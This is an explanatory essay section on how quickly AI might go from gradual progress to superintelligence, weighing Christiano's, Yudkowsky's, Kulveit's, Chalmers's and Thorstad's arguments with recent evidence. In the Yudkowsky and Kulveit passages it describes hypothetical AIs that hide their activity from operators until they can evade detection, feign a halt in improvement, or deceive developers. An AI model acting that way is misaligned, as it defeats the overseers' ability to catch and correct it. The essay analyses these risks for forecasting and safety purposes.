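The left column rises steadily, while the right column stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a test of 100 questions, a model that gets each digit right 60% of the time would probably get no answers right and seem to have no ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jumps in arithmetic scores became smooth curves. When they used larger tests, even small models did better than chance.

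Both columns describe the same progress, and which one matters depends on how people will use the results. A password with nine of its ten characters right won't open an account, so someone worried about theft should care about the right column. The left column is more useful as a warning because it starts to rise much earlier, but it can also make a large change look small. Going from 80% to 90% per digit is a gain of 12.5%, which a 15% rule would exempt, yet the share of completely correct answers more than triples.

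Giving partial credit doesn't always let researchers see an ability coming. They often find the score that makes progress look smooth only after the ability has appeared, and to predict the next ability they would have to choose the score beforehand. For some tasks, it is also unclear what counts as a nearly correct answer.

Later research suggests that some jumps are real, which Schaeffer and colleagues didn't rule out. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tasks, models did no better than chance until their general skill at predicting text passed a certain level, even when scoring gave partial credit. In 2025 Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many small models that differed only in their random starting values. On some tasks, the models split into those that learned the skill and those that didn't, with few in between, and larger models were more likely to learn it. The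 chance of success therefore rose gradually with size, but a developer who trained only one model of each size would have seen a sudden jump.

Better elicitation can give some warning of these jumps. Charlie Snell and colleagues showed in 2024 that an ability appears in smaller models when they are fine-tuned on the task than when they are only prompted. They measured how this shift depended on the amount of fine-tuning data, and used the results to predict, in some cases, whether a model trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability without fine-tuning. They tested this on abilities that larger models already had, so they knew which tasks to choose.

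## Whether gradual progress means a gradual takeoff

AI's abilities could improve gradually while their effect on the world increases suddenly. People who expect a gradual takeoff often reason that each AI will be only slightly better than the last, so it will change the world only slightly more. This assumes that small improvements in AI have only small effects.

### Christiano's argument and his test

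Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, gave the best-known version of the argument:

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI will have almost as much effect on the world.
3. Therefore the world will already have changed enormously when the incredibly capable AI arrives.

Premise 1 is about technology. A crude version of a machine is usually easier to build than a good one, so it usually comes first. Premise 2 is about the technology's effects. If both premises hold at every level of capability, we can work backwards from superintelligence through a series of weaker AIs without finding a sudden jump in their effects.

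Christiano called this a slow takeoff, but he expected it to be fast by ordinary standards. He thought AI that could make the world economy grow by 50% a year would probably come years, not decades, before AI that could make it grow by 100%. By his test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year.

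Perfectly smooth growth can pass or fail this test. Measure each year's growth in doublings, so that the first year in which output doubles counts as 1. If growth in each year is x times growth in the following year, the four years before that one add up to

x + x² + x³ + x⁴

doublings. Christiano is right if the sum is at least 1, which requires x to be at least about 0.52. If the growth rate doubles every two years, x is 0.71, and output grows 3.5-fold in those four years. If the growth rate doubles every six months, x is 0.25, and output grows by only 26% before it starts to double within a year. The dividing line is a growth rate that doubles about every 13 months.

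### Nearly the same machine, far less effect

In a 2021 commentary on Christiano's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky thought premise 1 was often true but proved very little (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). An hour before the first nuclear reactor could sustain a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost could, and it produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first plane, but the prototypes didn't fly at a fifth of its speed.

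His main example was chimpanzees. He estimated that they have at least 95% of the technology of the human brain, but they have nowhere near 10% of our effect on the world.

Yudkowsky also described thresholds outside the AI. Suppose an AI wants to do something its operators would stop. It would do nothing if it could hide only 95% of its activity, because they would catch it, but it might act if it could hide everything. A small gain in its ability to hide would then cause a large change in its behaviour, and nobody would have seen a milder version first.

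Laws and institutions create thresholds too. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if testing and approval take months. Yudkowsky expected such delays to keep economic growth at around 5% a year until a superintelligence, which wouldn't wait for approval, killed everyone. The economy would then fail Christiano's test even if the technology had improved smoothly.

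These examples show that premise 2 isn't a general law, though it could still be true of AI. Christiano could point to a long record of technologies that changed the world gradually, and he accepted that nuclear weapons were the biggest exception. The trends AI Impacts collected also suggest that large jumps happen but are unusual. Chimpanzees are a harder case for him, because they are the closest thing we have to a slightly worse version of a general intelligence.

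### What evolution wasn't selecting for

Christiano replied that chimpanzees are bad at technology because evolution selected them for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, and science hardly helps with that. Some simple change might have made them much better at building on each other's knowledge, but evolution didn't select for it. AI developers want their systems to be useful, so they will look for such changes and make them early.

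Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that designs brilliant products for years but has no sales department. When it opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. That can happen only if the chief executive has overlooked something obvious for years.

Yudkowsky answered that the example still shows what kinds of design are possible. Apes were selected for things like chipping stone tools and outwitting rivals, and with relatively few added genes, their descendants could eventually build nuclear reactors. So at least one small change in design brings a huge gain in generality, whatever led evolution to it. For Christiano to be right, developers must first find a less general kind of AI that transforms the economy for several years before anyone finds the more general kind.

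In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo divided Christiano's reply into two claims. Ngo was 50% confident that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. He was 30% confident that people will continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to their AIs. He called the claims very hard to make precise. If they are independent, his estimates imply a 15% chance that both are true.

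Culture may become useful abruptly, which is one reason to doubt the claim about animals. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the first bad copy is on average copy number 1/(1 − p). That is the 10th copy at 90% accuracy, the 20th at 95% and the 100th at 99%. For a species whose memory and attention improved steadily, culture would therefore be almost worthless for a long time and then very valuable. In that case there was no large benefit left unused before the change, and AI could go through a similar one.

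The claim about developers is doubtful because researchers also overlook things. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised early neural networks in a 1969 book, the field largely dismissed the approach, which now underlies nearly all of AI. Ngo adds that the later someone finds an overlooked idea, the bigger its effect could be, because more computing power will be available. Developers may also be unable to train for exactly what they want. If they train models on whatever is easy to measure and hope that the skills carry over, they are in much the same position as evolution. Ngo concludes that Christiano's reply is plausible but "far from fully convincing".

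Even if the reply succeeds, it covers only the abilities that developers are trying to improve. Christiano wrote that features of a technology change rapidly all the time when nobody is optimising them. Hardly any developer is trying to make AI better at hiding its plans, so his reasoning gives no grounds for expecting that ability to grow gradually. The danger from AI could therefore rise suddenly even if revenue from it rose smoothly.

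### A jump and a steep slope

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, thinks many disagreements about AI risk come from different intuitions about continuity. Kulveit's *Continuity Assumptions* (2022) distinguishes a true jump from a slope so steep it looks like a jump from far away. After a true jump, the first AI that tried to deceive its developers would already be good at it. On a steep slope, an intermediate system might try first and do it badly. The developers could then catch it, study it, try out ways of aligning it and use it to convince others of the danger.

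If an AI's skill at deception rises continuously from 0 to 100 on some scale, then by the intermediate value theorem it passes through every value in between, including 60. But the theorem doesn't determine how long the skill stays near 60, which could be a year or a thousandth of a second.

To guarantee time as well, we need a limit on speed. If the skill never rises by more than M points a year, getting from u to v takes at least

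(v − u) / M

years. Suppose developers can detect deception once the skill reaches 60, lose control at 100 and need six months to respond. They have enough time if the skill rises by at most 80 points a year. If it rises by 800 points a year, they have about 18 days. The curve is continuous in both cases, so continuity isn't what protects them.

A reader of Kulveit's essay made this point with an extreme case, in which a newly invented learning algorithm reaches the level of a preschool child after a day of training and becomes a superintelligence the next day. Kulveit replied that developers could still choose to stop at roughly human level if they had fast enough monitoring. Another reader objected that the AI might pretend to have stopped improving. The first reader expected the change to take a year or two, but thought even that would be too little time to respond, because the safety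 problems would be hard and competition would rule out a pause.

In a comment on *The Problem*, an essay about the danger of superintelligence, one reader argues that wildly superhuman AIs would arrive in a crucially different world if AIs about as good as people at most skilled work had already existed for several years.

Kulveit also distinguishes progress over calendar time from progress over the course of training. AlphaGo looks like a sudden jump if we plot Go programs by date, but the jump is much smaller if we plot them by the effort that went into learning. A model passes through many intermediate stages while it trains, even if the public sees only the last one, and developers can learn from those stages if they stop to test them.

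### Chain reactions

Self-improvement is the most common reason for expecting a fast takeoff. Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that feedback doesn't work that way, and again used the reactor as his example.

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one, so after n generations the number of neutrons has changed by a factor of kⁿ. After 10,000 generations, a million neutrons become about 45 if k is 0.999 and about 22 billion if k is 1.001. A 0.2% change in k can therefore turn a reaction that dies out into one that grows until something stops it.

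But a reaction just above the threshold grows slowly. With k at 1.001, the number of neutrons doubles every 693 generations, so the doubling time depends on how long a generation lasts. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, k was about 1.0006 and the power doubled about every two minutes. The team watched it for a few minutes and shut it down. They had time to do this because some of the neutrons, less than 1%, come out seconds after the atom splits. Without these late neutrons, the power would have doubled every second or two.

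Yudkowsky's example shows that a tiny improvement can completely change where a process ends up, but not that the process gets there quickly. For AI to go from mediocre to superhuman in hours, the feedback would have to become much stronger than the minimum in that time, or each round of improvement would have to be extremely short, whereas training a leading model currently takes months.

Astral Codex Ten argues that AI may not have such a threshold, because improvements don't disappear the way neutrons do. Someone who could edit their own brain and made one small improvement a year would eventually become superintelligent. How quickly this happens depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. The next one might come sooner because the person is now smarter, or later because they have already found the easiest improvements.

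### Whether each AI can build a better one

Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion assumes that the researcher's growing ability keeps the gains from shrinking. Under his proportionality thesis, more intelligence brings proportionately more ability to design intelligent systems, so each generation's gain is at least as large as the last. As evidence, he compares Alan Turing with an average person. The difference in their design abilities seems fairly small, but Turing helped to invent the computer and the average person would have invented nothing of importance.

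Chalmers also describes how such an explosion could speed up. Suppose it takes two years of a researcher's thinking to double the speed of computers, and the researchers are AIs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. All the doublings together take less than four years, however many there are. The laws of physics would stop this at some point, but Chalmers sees no reason to think human thought is near the limit.

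Chalmers's argument requires only some ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and the ones we care about. It doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence. The link may be stronger for some abilities than for others. Chalmers finds it more plausible that an explosion would extend to the capacity to do science than to the capacity to be happy. This bears on Christiano's premise 2, since an AI could become a far better programmer without becoming much better at getting a factory built.

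Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that the proportionality thesis may have held in Turing's day and failed since, because the easiest discoveries are made first and later ones are harder to reach. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from more than 40 in the 1950s to less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the research productivity of the chip industry fell by a factor of 18. Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings and weather forecasts.

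This is a strong objection to Chalmers's evidence, because one example from the start of a field can't show what happens a hundred generations later. It is a weaker objection to the explosion. Chips kept improving at a steady pace because the industry kept doing more research, and AIs that do research would do more of it as they improved.

The outcome depends on which grows faster, the difficulty or the supply of research. Let r be the number of times AI software doubles in ability when the total research ever done on it doubles. Each doubling of ability then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Suppose that AIs do all the research on a fixed number of computers, and that AIs with twice the ability do twice as much research a year. The time each doubling takes is then

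2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, the doublings get faster. If r is below 1, they get slower. The table shows how long ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold gain, would take if the first took a year.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 24.6 years |
| 0.95 | 4% longer | 11.8 years |
| 1.05 | 3% shorter | 8.7 years |
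| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6.3 years |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 2.7 years |

An r of 1 is the threshold between progress that fades and progress that eventually runs away. But nothing dramatic happens at that threshold over the first ten doublings, just as nothing dramatic happened in the first few minutes that Fermi's reactor ran.

### Models of takeoff

In 2023 Open Philanthropy published a report in which Tom Davidson tried to estimate the speed of takeoff directly. His estimate is based on effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with the quality of the algorithms. He estimated how much more effective compute developers would need to go from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives his estimate for this transition as about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another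 year.

In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research organisation Forethought, studied what would happen once AI could do all the research on AI software. They thought r would then be between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle estimate of 1.2, and would fall as the software approached its limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

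*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is faster. In it, AIs overtake the best human programmers in March 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. GATE, a model the research organisation Epoch AI released in 2025, covers the whole economy, including investment in chips and the automation of ordinary work. In the model, the share of tasks AI can do is a smooth function of effective compute.

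These models can't support Christiano's premise 1, because they assume that abilities rise smoothly with research or computing power. They estimate how long the stages in between would last. The estimates range from months to years, depending mainly on numbers like r that nobody has measured well.

### How much of the research AI does

AI will do part of the research before it can do all of it. Suppose AI does a share s of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace. Research then goes 1/(1 − s) times as fast: twice as fast when s is 50%, ten times at 90% and 100 times at 99%.

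This arithmetic supports both sides. Thorstad uses it to show how a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process, since automating nine-tenths of the process makes it at most ten times faster. Christiano thinks people will no longer be much of a bottleneck by the time they leave the process altogether, so their departure won't cause a jump. But speed rises very steeply as automation nears completion. Going from 98% to 99% doubles the speed, and the change would hardly show up in a survey of how much work AI does.

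Developers already use AI for a large part of their programming. In October 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was writing about 90% of the code on many of the company's teams. If programming were half of the research and that 90% took no time to write, the research would go about 1.8 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if people had to check the code. It would be larger if AI also helped with the other half of the research, as copies of Claude did in 2026 when they ran their own alignment experiments.

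People's impressions of how much AI tools speed up their work are unreliable, so an AI developer can't measure the speedup by asking its staff. In 2025 METR had 16 experienced programmers do some of their tasks with AI tools and some without. They took 19% longer with the tools but believed they had been 20% faster. The slowdown itself is little evidence of how useful the tools are now, because they have improved a great deal since then.

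A developer could instead look for a bend in its models' progress, but the bend would appear only after a delay. TheZvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, notes that Anthropic's test of this kind measured past progress, so it couldn't include any gains from using its newest model, Claude Mythos, for research. Those gains would take another few months to appear.

AIs that can't do research alone already speed it up, which is evidence for Christiano's premise 2. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar argument from Codex, an early programming assistant that probably made AI research slightly easier but didn't lead to superintelligence within days.

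### How far Mythos ran ahead

The clearest recent candidate for a jump is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered the model so good at hacking that in April 2026 it gave access only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, mostly of how well models exploit known security flaws, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

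Seven months is small next to the jumps that AI Impacts recorded, which were all of ten years or more. But AI can now improve a lot in seven months. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a UK government estimate that AI's hacking abilities double every four months, compared with every eight months before. At the faster rate, they grow 3.4-fold in seven months. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also describes a steep trend more than a break from it, calling the model a step up at a time when such abilities were already improving rapidly.

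This mostly supports premise 1. Anthropic had a slightly worse version of Mythos Preview, an earlier checkpoint that scored close to GPT-5.5. People disagreed about whether Mythos was a leap partly because they were comparing different versions. The size of a leap also depends on whether it is measured against one company's trend or the industry's. TheZvi reports an analysis by Ramez Naam in which Mythos broke the trend in general ability for Anthropic's models but not for the industry, because Anthropic had gone from well behind OpenAI to slightly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt disputed whether that analysis meant anything.

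The effects were less smooth. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious security flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI doubts that the model's greater skill explains all of this, because Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for the search. Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used piece of software that several AI tools had already checked. Older models could perhaps have found many of the other flaws if someone had paid for the search.

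If so, the ability grew gradually, but its effect came suddenly once one company spent the money. That is evidence against premise 2, though it comes from one field over two months. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, was undecided about the model but made the general point that a straight trend line doesn't rule out huge jumps in practical impact.

### One bet, and world output

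Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to test their disagreement, because both expected fairly ordinary progress for several years. They agreed on one bet, about whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put his probability below 8% and Yudkowsky's above 16%. Yudkowsky won, as Google and OpenAI both announced models in July 2025 that solved five of the six problems.

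Christiano had written beforehand that losing might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he had also warned that the bet would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in fields with heavy investment, since few people had worked on proving theorems by machine. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) found the result uninformative for another reason, which is that the five problems AI solved were no harder than ones it could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. If we had trusted Christiano and Yudkowsky equally before the bet, its odds would lead us to trust Yudkowsky about twice as much as Christiano, which is a modest change for a question this large.

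Christiano's own test has not been settled yet. The world economy was growing by about 3% a year in 2026. If a four-year doubling had begun at the start of that year, growth would have to average almost 25% a year over the next three years. A nine-month takeoff like the one in *AI 2027* would leave no time for a four-year doubling first, even though each AI in that scenario is only somewhat better than the one before.
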